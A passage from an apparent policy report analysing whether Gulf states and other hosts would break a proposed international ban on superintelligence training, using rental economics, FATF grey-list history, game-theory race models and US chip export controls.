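A ban would first bind the companies that now pay the most for computing. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and Google pays it $920 million a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Anthropic's payments include rent for a single site, Colossus 1, which was $1.25 billion a month when *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) described the deal. Companies with such budgets could afford several of the bills in the table. They would also have the most to lose, since a secret run abroad would expose their executives to prosecution and their lawful business to closure. Chinese developers would face the same risks once Beijing enforced the ban.

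That leaves smaller buyers. France's Mistral and other developers outside the two powers have far less money, and their own governments might have joined the agreement. Researchers who had lost their jobs could form a new company, but they would need an investor willing to put billions into an illegal project.

Any private customer would also struggle to recover the cost of training. Developers pay for training by selling access to the model, but selling one that outperformed every legal model would expose the banned training run. The owner could instead use the model in secret, for example to trade on financial markets, or pass it off as an improved version of an older one. Either option would bring in less than open sales to millions of users and become riskier as the business grew.

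A state outside the agreement with money but few chips could pay for a training run from its budget and keep the model for its own use, so it wouldn't need a product to sell. Russia, for instance, has capable researchers and oil income but cannot lawfully buy advanced American chips. The host's own government could also be a buyer, but the host country would earn no outside income from it. If a ban held in the United States and China, the buyers would probably be a few governments and perhaps some very rich individuals, which would not give a host enough steady business to build an industry.

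### Why a share would tempt a state more than rent

A customer who cannot pay 14 times the normal rent could offer the host part ownership of the finished system. This changes the calculation, because the customer's budget limits the rent while the value of a share depends on the system. The host would keep its share only if the project worked and nobody stopped it, so accepting pays if

(1 − p) × q × s × V > p × loss

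Here q is the chance that the project succeeds, s is the host's share, and V is the value of the system to its owners. If the odds of detection and response are even, the chance of success is one in ten and the host's share is half, the left side is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × V, or 2.5% of V. The right side is half the potential loss, so the system would have to be worth more than $400 billion to justify risking $20 billion, and more than $2 trillion to justify risking $100 billion.

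Those are large sums, but a government that expected ASI to transform the world economy could easily find them plausible. It could also use the system, which it could not buy with any amount of rent. Detection counts twice in this calculation because a host that is caught pays the penalty and loses its share. At p = 90%, even with the $20 billion loss, the system would have to be worth $3.6 trillion for hosting to pay.

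The answer depends on V, which nobody knows. If MIRI is right about the danger of ASI, V is negative and no share of it is worth having. A ruler who thinks MIRI is wrong would see the ban as keeping competitors out of a very valuable market. Two host governments could therefore make opposite decisions based on the same evidence about costs and penalties.

### How profitable Gulf data centers are

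The threat of losing lawful business works only if that business is worth keeping. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that speed matters most to a data center's value. In their model, each year of delay costs an American site roughly $550 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that before the war, a 100-megawatt project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Officials in the UAE can order state utilities to connect a favored project.

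The advantage makes a data center in the UAE worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared only building and operating costs and found them similar in the two countries, with energy cheaper in the United States. It left out differences in how long very large sites take to connect to the grid, so its result is compatible with the Carnegie one. Both suggest that foreign companies could put their data centers elsewhere without losing much money.

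The war removes even this small lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war as a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5% of capital cost. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. With a year's delay and twice the increases in construction and insurance costs, it falls 7.8% behind and drops to sixth of the ten countries studied. The insurance figures may be too low, since the paper cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf had risen nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. At that rate, a premium of 0.5% of capital cost would insure only a tenth of the investment.

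Demand is harder to judge. Just Security noted signs of weakening demand in the region for the best chips, citing a May 2026 interview in which Humain's executives gave few specifics about their plans and the UAE AI minister's talk of measured expansion instead of building "blindly" ahead of customers. Slow export licensing could explain some of this, and Humain did find an American customer for more than half of its latest expansion with Nvidia. TradeArabia's *GCC data centre investment surpasses $93bn* (2026) reported more than 174 active data center projects in the Gulf monarchies, worth over $93 billion, but MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) described the pipeline as almost entirely at the design stage.

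Because little of the Gulf's computing capacity exists yet, it would mostly lose future chips, and a ban would reduce their value. In the Carnegie model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data center's value. If the same ratio held for a large fall, halving rents would remove about 85% of the value, and the $20 billion loss in the table would shrink to $3 billion. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a ban would weaken commercial penalties by reducing the value of the legal business that hosts would lose for cheating.

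Weak demand also reduces what a host gives up by breaking the ban, since idle chips can be used for banned training without losing any rent. The risk from purely commercial motives would be greatest in a state that had finished its data centers and then lost its tenants. Malaysia, with its larger working capacity, is closer to that position than the Gulf. If a coalition steered legal inference work toward such sites, their governments would risk losing that business by breaking the ban.

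### What a ban would do to Gulf investments

Gulf funds own stakes in companies that a ban would restrict. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round and helped launch its American Stargate project. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding has invested in xAI. MGX has also increased its investment in a Paris data center whose main user will be Mistral, and Saudi Aramco has bought a stake in Pasqal, a French quantum computer maker. According to Just Security, the French investments are a way to keep options outside the American and Chinese technology industries.

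Investors value AI developers largely for models that do not exist yet. A ban on building those models would probably wipe out much of the value of the Gulf states' stakes on the day it took effect, whatever those states did. Their governments therefore have a reason to oppose a ban, or to ask for compensation as a condition of joining. Mistral could avoid this loss only if France stayed out. Pasqal would lose less, because the draft agreement restricts AI training and chips but not quantum computing.

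Once a ban was in force, Gulf funds could not recover that loss by selling their shares, and a government might see training at home as a way to win it back. But the shares would keep some value, because the companies could still sell access to existing models. That would give the government a reason not to host banned training, since the shares would be held in the United States and France, where a court or finance ministry could freeze them.

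Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage well over a trillion dollars, much of it in Western markets, so Western governments could freeze $100 billion of it. They have already acted on this scale, freezing around $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. But that freeze did not end Russia's war in Ukraine, so the threat of one may not deter a government that believes it is fighting for something vital.

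American ownership might also restrain G42. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that the company will "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security. That would give American prosecutors more power over its managers, and its owners could lose their investment if it broke the ban.

### The UAE on the financial grey list

The UAE has already had to choose between profitable but suspect business and its standing in foreign markets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, keeps a "grey list" of countries whose controls are too weak. FATF added the UAE on March 4, 2022, two years after a highly critical evaluation.

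The business at issue was close to the center of Dubai's economy. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) notes that the UAE had become attractive for trade and investment, and also to people with criminal proceeds. The concerns covered banks, precious metals, gemstones and property, according to the compliance journalist Tayib. In these legitimate industries, dirty money looks much like clean money, as a banned training run might look like lawful use of a data center.

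Grey-listing subjects a country to closer monitoring but carries no fine or trade sanction. It also leads many foreign banks to check the country's transactions more carefully, which delays business at a financial center and drives away customers. FATF required the UAE to complete an action plan before it could be removed from the list, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *UAE removed from the FATF grey list* explains.

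The UAE government set up an executive office to fight money laundering and a special court for financial crime, and it issued new guidelines for banks and other businesses, according to Investment International. FATF removed the country from its greylist on February 23, 2024, after an inspection visit. Vixio's *FATF Takes UAE Off Greylist* (2024) notes that the UAE spent less than two years on the list, while Pakistan spent four. The foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed al Nahyan, said the decision would "strengthen the country's leading status and competitiveness", Dawn reported.

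Critics doubted that the underlying business had changed. Leaked property records showed that Russian political figures and convicted European white-collar criminals owned homes in Dubai as of 2020. Transparency International's *Unfinished business* says that most of the people identified in such reports had bought in their own names, so the authorities could have found them easily. The organization saw no evidence that the UAE had pursued these properties. The European Union kept the UAE on its own high-risk list when FATF removed the country from its watch list, according to The Express Tribune's *UAE dropped from FATF's financial crime watch list in win for nation* (2024). The EU did not remove it until 2025.

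### A haven or a hub

One reading of this history is that the UAE is a haven, profiting from business that other countries turn away. Its government changed institutions but left many of the customers alone. A haven earns more as its competitors close, so a worldwide ban would make the last open data center extremely valuable. The government could host a banned customer without inviting one. It could let operators resell computing, ask few questions about the final tenant's work, and blame a private company if the training run came to light.

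On the other reading, the UAE is a hub that protects its access to markets. A listing that carried no sanctions was enough to make it create a court, reorganize its enforcement and accept foreign inspection, all within two years. A ban backed by the United States and China could threaten much more. Foreign governments also have more leverage over AI than over property, because data centers depend on foreign tenants and on chips from American suppliers. The UAE would therefore lose more by risking its market access than it would gain from a few billion more in rent.

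The hub reading better fits what a host could earn and lose. Money laundering brings in fees from thousands of customers year after year, and a single case rarely puts the whole business at risk. A banned training run would have only a handful of possible customers, might bring in only one payment, and could lead to a penalty on the host's entire economy. The haven reading remains plausible where a tenant deceives its host or the host has chosen not to look, because neither case requires the government to decide that the gain is worth the risk.

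Under either reading, the UAE did what FATF checked and, if Transparency International is right, much less about what FATF did not insist on. A host under the draft agreement could similarly pass a law, report its data centers and file the register every 90 days while making little effort to find out what its largest tenants were computing. FATF could take the UAE off its list with suspect money still in Dubai property because FATF aimed to reduce a continuing problem. A ban has less room for partial success, since one four-month project could produce the model the ban was meant to prevent.

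## Testing whether prestige or security would lead a state to host it

A government may accept a poor financial return on a data center if the project serves other aims. The Gulf states have three such aims in AI: prestige as AI powers, an economy that can outlast oil, and protection by a great power that depends on their data centers. Ministers talk freely about the first two but much less about protection, so the evidence for that aim comes mainly from analysts who infer it from the governments' actions.

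### The UAE's search for standing

The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, from the late 2010s, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2031. The first of its eight objectives is to build a reputation as an "AI destination", with a national brand to promote it. The government chose to focus on industries that would use AI, including energy, logistics and tourism, rather than try to lead in every technology. It estimated that output could rise by 335 billion dirhams ($91 billion) if every industry automated as far as it could. Another objective is to help write international rules for AI, and a government that wanted to be known for this would damage its reputation by breaking a global ban.

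Recent statements also emphasize using AI over training new models. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, wants the country to become the world's "factory of intelligence" and produce 60 trillion tokens, about 60% of the global total, but he gave no date (Cabral 2025, *UAE to produce 60 trillion AI tokens*). Producing tokens is inference, which would stay legal on older models. In April 2026 the cabinet ordered half of all government sectors and services to adopt AI agents within two years (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*).

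A ban might even help the UAE in one respect. American and Chinese developers would have to stop improving their models, and countries would compete over who used existing AI best. The UAE's own models have been weaker in some researchers' view. Independent researchers quoted in DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) thought K2 Think's performance was overstated, and others found the results from Jais "surprisingly poor".

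Prestige is also hard to combine with secrecy. A government gains prestige from achievements others know about, but it would have to hide a banned training run at least until the run succeeded. A government seeking prestige could still defy the ban openly, or start a secret project that it planned to reveal once nobody could stop it. Nothing in the UAE's published plans suggests either.

### Saudi Arabia's search for a new export

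Saudi Arabia puts more weight on replacing oil, which has historically supplied over 40% of its GDP and 80% of its export revenue, according to the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington. Under Vision 2030, the economic plan the kingdom announced in 2016, computing is supposed to become one of the replacements, with customers across Africa and Asia.

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, describes the business much as an oil executive might. "AI is an energy game," he said, according to Zawya's *Humain CEO says AI success depends on execution*. He wants Saudi Arabia to export more AI tokens than any other country, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world's largest AI token exporter* (2026). Riyadh also cares about prestige, and Amin aims to make Saudi Arabia the third-largest AI market after the United States and China, as Alrajjal reported in *Saudi Arabia is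 making a massive bet*.

Saudi Arabia's communications ministry signed an agreement with Humain in January that is partly meant to prepare the kingdom for wider use of AI applications (MCIT 2026). The minister, Abdullah Alswaha, has cited Saudi projects in health care, energy and chemistry as models for how the ministry aims to deploy AI at scale. But the plans still include training. Amin says foreign companies, including Amazon and xAI, are hosting or committing to training work in the kingdom as well as inference.

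Humain also needs outside investment. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on the state, and that Humain is preparing to sell shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Consultants at Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it borrowed, even if only half the announced capacity gets built. It would be hard to hide a banned training run in a company with audited accounts, foreign lenders and American shareholders. Riyadh would have a strong reason to oppose a ban that ruined the export plan, but secretly hosting one customer could not make up for the loss of an industry.

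### Protection, and what the war did to it

Hosting data centers that American companies depend on could bring Abu Dhabi protection, because Washington would have more reason to defend it. According to Just Security, the Gulf's large commitments to American AI technology in 2025 led to speculation that governments were trying to secure American support for a future without oil. The Straits Times reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips. The evidence for Saudi Arabia is thinner. The crown prince unveiled Humain just before Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh in May 2025, which suggests he wanted closer ties with Washington but does not show that he expected the data centers to bring military help.

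The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

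*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Six months later, in September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline.

The Guards also threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of the Stargate campus if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

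American ownership therefore did not deter Iran and, by Iran's own account, gave it a reason to strike. Iran threatened Stargate to influence decisions in Washington over which Abu Dhabi had little control. American forces may still have prevented much worse damage, since nobody can observe how the war would have gone without them.

There is good evidence that the war increased Gulf dependence on Washington. The UAE's long-range missile defenses are largely American, and the redesigned campus will need more air defense. In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains and critical infrastructure, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. Mohammed Soliman, a technology adviser quoted by Hancock, said both G42 and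 Humain want to stay within the American AI ecosystem and see outside investors as a way to do so. Major firms seem willing to stay too. Speakers at a forum in June said they "aren't going to walk away", according to Combs's *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (2026).

The UAE also shows signs of hedging. Just Security describes growing Emirati frustration with the United States before it eased its export controls in July, and notes that the UAE made no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. But the evidence for dependence is stronger, because the chips and software in the largest projects are American, while the hedges so far consist mostly of diplomatic freedom and the French investments.

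A government that depends on American protection would lose it by hosting training that the United States had helped to ban, just as it gave other states a reason to attack. The war also showed that a few drones can disable a data center for months, and a banned training run would need its chips to work together for weeks or longer. The danger of a state hosting the run anyway would come from a ruler who concluded that no foreign power was reliable and that ASI would make protectors unnecessary.

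### Why a trailing state might race while the leader pauses

That ruler's choice depends partly on what other states do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Their model has two states, a leader and a trailing state. Each either races toward ASI or pauses to make it safe. Four quantities determine what they do:

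- The **capability gap** (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing, research and wealth.
- The **winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely receives 1, and the loser receives 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of losing control** (C) measures a catastrophe against the value of a safe win. At C = 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Both states suffer it, whoever caused it.
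- **Uncertainty** (σ) is the role of luck in deciding who gets there first.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). But a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that wins after pausing has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, so it is better treated as an assumption than a measurement.

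Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.2 and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing alone then roughly doubles a state's odds.

1. The leader could raise its chance of winning from 90% to 95% by racing. It would keep control in only 85% of those cases, so its chance of a safe win would fall to 81%. It does better by pausing, even if a catastrophe costs nothing beyond the lost prize.
2. The trailing state could raise its chance from 10% to 19%. After the same 15% deduction, its chance of a safe win is 16%, which is still 6 points better than before.
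3. In exchange, the trailing state accepts a 2.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing is worth that risk to it as long as C is below about 6.2 ÷ 2.9, or 2.2.

The leader has little to gain from speed because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state will probably lose if it is careful, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion, one of four in their model. The table gives the values of C that produce each situation when W = 1 and σ = 0.2.

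| Situation | What the states do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below 0.8 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | Equal states, C from 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | Leader at 90%, C below 2.2 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 2.2 in both cases |

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. With the leader at 90%, the trailing state races only if C is below 0.6 when W is 0.5, and it never races when W is under about 0.3. Greater certainty makes pausing less attractive. Halving σ while keeping W = 1 and the same capability gap raises the value of C below which the trailing state races from 2.2 to 4.1, because it is then less likely to win safely by luck.

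### A host state is not a second superpower

Subversion looks like what a ban's designers would fear: the leading powers stop and a state behind them carries on. But Roussel and colleagues had the United States and China in mind, and they justify using a two-player model because computing and talent are so concentrated. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also write about those two powers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and warn that a race could end in being overtaken, in war or in loss of control. War would be a greater danger for a Gulf state, which has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its project.

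The model also assumes that racing brings no expense or punishment. If the leader's chance of winning is 99%, racing raises the trailing state's chance of a safe win only from 1% to 1.8%. Oddly, the trailing state is still slightly more willing to race than before, because its chance of causing a catastrophe is also tiny. A real training run costs money and invites punishment, and this race would be a bad bet if the expected losses from both exceeded 0.8% of the value of the prize. A smaller penalty is therefore enough to deter a host that is further behind.

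A pause in the model also differs from a lasting ban, because one of the states still wins after both have paused. Under a lasting ban no state would win, so a host that obeyed it would keep its existing business and would not fall behind a rival with ASI.

A simpler calculation suits a host better. Suppose that the ban holds everywhere else and a customer wants to train ASI in the host's data centers. The customer offers the host a tenth of the benefits, and the host would suffer the full cost of a catastrophe. If the training run produces ASI, the host can expect

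0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × C = 0.085 − 0.15 × C

This is positive only if C is below 0.57. If a catastrophe is as bad for the host as a complete win would be good (C = 1), the host expects to lose 0.065. A superpower that kept all the benefits would expect to gain 0.70 under the same conditions. The chance that the run succeeds scales the gain and the harm equally, so it affects whether the host should agree only when the host also weighs a penalty for getting caught.

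The table gives the highest value of C at which hosting would be worthwhile before any penalty. The columns use different estimates of the chance of losing control.

| Host's share of the benefits | 15% chance | 5% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 100% | 5.7 | 19 | 99 |

A host with a small share in the system should therefore refuse on any of the more worrying risk estimates. A government that expected to own the system outright might accept, especially if it thought the risk was small. Such governments are much rarer than hosts that sell computing time, because they would need their own researchers or a customer willing to hand over control.

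### Whether leaders believe in the danger

The difference between the 15% and 1% columns is large enough to reverse a decision. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious risk. They cite opinion polls, expert letters and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. But much of the other evidence is American or British, and signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government.

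In early 2026 Al Olama warned against over-regulating AI, citing Britain's nineteenth-century rules for cars as a cautionary example, the Khaleej Times reported. But later that year he called for stronger global governance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*. That appeal concerned fair access and the concentration of power rather than a machine that nobody can control, so a minister could hold both views and still think the chance of losing control was 1%.

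### Fear of exclusion

A government worried about concentrated power could support a ban or break one. If the ban stops everyone, the UAE has no ASI, but neither does anyone else. If Emirati leaders suspect that the United States and China are continuing in secret, the model of Roussel and colleagues applies again with a winner's advantage close to 1, and racing becomes attractive at much higher values of C. A ban that gave two governments control over inspections and exceptions would invite that suspicion, even if both of them obeyed it.

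### Rivalry between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

A host might also fear its neighbor. If Abu Dhabi refuses a customer who then goes to Riyadh, the refusal costs Abu Dhabi its share and does little to prevent a catastrophe. Let r be the chance that another host accepts and the training run goes ahead just as it would have in Abu Dhabi. The highest acceptable C is then

(0.85 × share) ÷ (0.15 × (1 − r))

For a 10% share, this limit is 0.57 when nobody else would accept. It rises to 1.1 when r is 50% and 5.7 when r is 90%. Two hosts could therefore each agree to something that either would have refused as the only possible host. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that adding more players to their model would leave less room for a pause.

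The UAE's goal of producing 60% of the world's AI tokens already conflicts with Saudi Arabia's goal of exporting more than anyone else, unless most of the UAE's output stays at home. Saudi Arabia has about 12 watts of data center capacity per person, compared with around 50 in the UAE, and lacks the UAE's favored status under American export controls. Just Security expects Riyadh to demand the same treatment.

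Saudi Arabia has competed hard for business before. Since 2024 it has generally refused government contracts to foreign companies without a regional headquarters in the kingdom, a rule widely seen as aimed at Dubai. Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the country. This is all competition for lawful business, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has shown any interest in outbidding the other for illegal work. Their rivalry could even help enforce a ban, because each country would have a reason to watch its neighbor and report what it found.

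### Fast decisions by a few people

Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single decision-maker and acknowledge that elections and party politics make this unrealistic for the United States. The assumption fits a Gulf monarchy better. The Baker Institute (2026), a research center at Rice University, lists committed political leadership among the region's advantages in AI. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both the main AI company and national security, and the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI agents.

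Concentrated authority would make a banned project easier to start, since few people would need to agree and critics would have little chance to object. It would also make a project easier to stop, and foreign governments would know whom to persuade or threaten. The UAE ended its AI ties with China in 2023, according to a report that DW cites, though American officials continued to worry about G42's reported links to the Chinese technology company Huawei. But a commitment that rests on the judgment of a few people can change when they change their minds or are replaced, and there would probably be no independent court or elected opposition to hold a new ruler to it.

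## Withholding new chips: what suppliers have demanded and obtained

Governments that wanted to hold a host state's rulers to a ban would need to control something those rulers value and cannot replace. New AI chips are the obvious candidate because no host state can make them. The United States has attached conditions to chip sales since 2023, which provides fairly good evidence of what host states will concede for chips. The evidence is weaker on whether they would give up a chance at superintelligence, because no supplier has asked them to.

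### Where the supply chain narrows

Nearly every advanced AI chip sold outside China depends on the same few companies. The American companies Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of them, using largely American software. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the chips, printing the finest circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

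| Step | Main companies | Governments with direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States for TSMC's plants in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

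Refusals to supply take effect at different speeds along the chip supply chain. Nvidia can hold back a finished server within days. If the memory makers refused to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM), production would stop once factories had used up their stocks. Withholding lithography machines would take years to matter, since existing machines would keep running, but it prevents a country from building its own chip industry. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. In 2024, TSMC and Samsung reportedly discussed building factories in the UAE, which would have needed the same Dutch machines.

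Beijing claims Taiwan and would probably object to Taiwan signing the treaty as a state, yet the coalition would need TSMC to comply. American export law offers a way around this because it already binds TSMC.

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods that other countries make with American technology. For AI chips, the test has three parts:

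1. The chip's performance is above a set threshold.
2. The chip is a direct product of American software or technology, or comes from a factory whose major equipment is. Every leading chip factory depends on American tools.
3. The destination falls within the rule. For advanced AI chips, the rule covers the whole world.

A chip that meets all three conditions needs whatever license American law requires for that buyer, even if the chip never enters the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department kept this worldwide reach when it revised its chip controls in November 2026.

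In May 2020, Commerce extended the rule to Huawei's chip orders, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company in mid-September. But Huawei later obtained processors from TSMC, probably more than two million, through an intermediary that hid the real customer. Commerce responded with a rule that makes factories presume an advanced chip needs a license unless an approved designer ordered it or other evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 revision leaves designers in countries that need licenses fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A host state that tried to avoid relying on Nvidia by designing its own chip would have trouble finding a manufacturer.

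### What Washington asked for, and how long it took

The table lists six rounds of American demands.

| Round | Demand | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf licensing, from August 2023 | A license for advanced chips | Limited shipments to Microsoft's data centers in the UAE | About 16 months to a reported approval |
| G42 and China, from late 2023 | Remove Chinese equipment and sell Chinese shareholdings | G42 agreed, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion | About five months |
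| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | National limits on chips, with security standards | Commerce withdrew the rule | Four months |
| Licenses under the 2025 deals | Investment in the United States, plus security and reporting | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain | Six months |
| UAE exemptions, July 2026 | G42 and Core42 must become American companies | Both can buy chips without a license for now | Deadline of April 6, 2027 |
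| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licenses for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Nvidia reportedly halted some shipments | One week for the halt, 90 days for data centers |

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that American officials required licenses to export its best chips to parts of the Middle East. A broader rule took effect that November and covered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It also covered companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever they operated, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

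G42 was the main target in the Gulf. It used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. By February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed a security agreement that the US and UAE governments had helped shape.

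This is the largest concession that a host state's national champion has made for American chips. G42 made it quickly, though American worries about its links to Huawei persisted afterward. But G42 was replacing its suppliers with better ones, whereas under a ban it would have to forgo something no partner could supply in another form. A promise to avoid Chinese technology would also lose most of its value as a concession, since Beijing would be helping to enforce the ban.

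The UAE was slow to receive chips in return. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in November 2025 that the company had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, into the UAE under Biden-era licenses. That equals about 6,800 H100s, or less than 3% of the capacity planned for the first part of Stargate UAE. The chips went to data centers that Microsoft controlled, so Washington was still unwilling to trust G42 with many chips of its own.

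### The limits that Commerce withdrew

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have limited most countries, including the Gulf states, Malaysia and Singapore, to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with larger amounts for companies that met strict security standards. G42's later license for 35,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 87,500 H100s, exceeds that limit on its own.

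Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). On May 13, two days before those requirements were due to take effect, Commerce announced that it would not enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments had protested, but the change of president probably mattered more. By waiting, the host states avoided the strictest limits Washington had ever proposed for them.

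The withdrawal also left unclear whether Chinese companies still needed licenses for chips they used outside China, and Commerce did not settle the matter until May 31, 2026. Nobody knows how many chips these companies bought in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centers that had received chips without a valid license could keep using them until further notice, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. Under a ban, a host could import a cluster and finish a banned training run during a gap that long.

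### Licenses in return for investment

The Trump administration replaced national limits with separate deals. Under the May 2025 framework, the UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to tighten its protection of American technology. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

Approval still took months. In September Microsoft received licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. In October Commerce reportedly approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies in the UAE, after the Emiratis had made specific investment plans. G42 was not among the buyers and had to wait until November, when Commerce authorized both it and Humain on condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements.

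The companies easiest for Washington to punish received chips first, which shows some care in the order of approvals. The investment terms had a different purpose, since a promise to build data centers in Texas does nothing to prevent misuse of chips in Abu Dhabi but gives American officials a reason to keep the sales going. The security and reporting terms are the useful precedent for a ban because they show that both Gulf champions will accept foreign conditions on their own equipment.

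### The UAE's exemptions

In July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of favored destinations. This did not end chip licensing for the country as a whole. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the requirement unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved organizations:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
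- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

These are the country's largest likely buyers, so the remaining license requirement mostly affects smaller companies and newcomers. Newcomers can apply to join the list, and the Commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The text does not mention the Defense or Energy departments, which normally help review export licenses.

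Washington's exemption for Emirati government agencies is the most troubling for a ban. It sets no limit on the number of chips, and it covers the armed forces. They would be the part of the state best able to hide a banned training run, because they can keep outsiders away from a data center more easily than a cloud company can.

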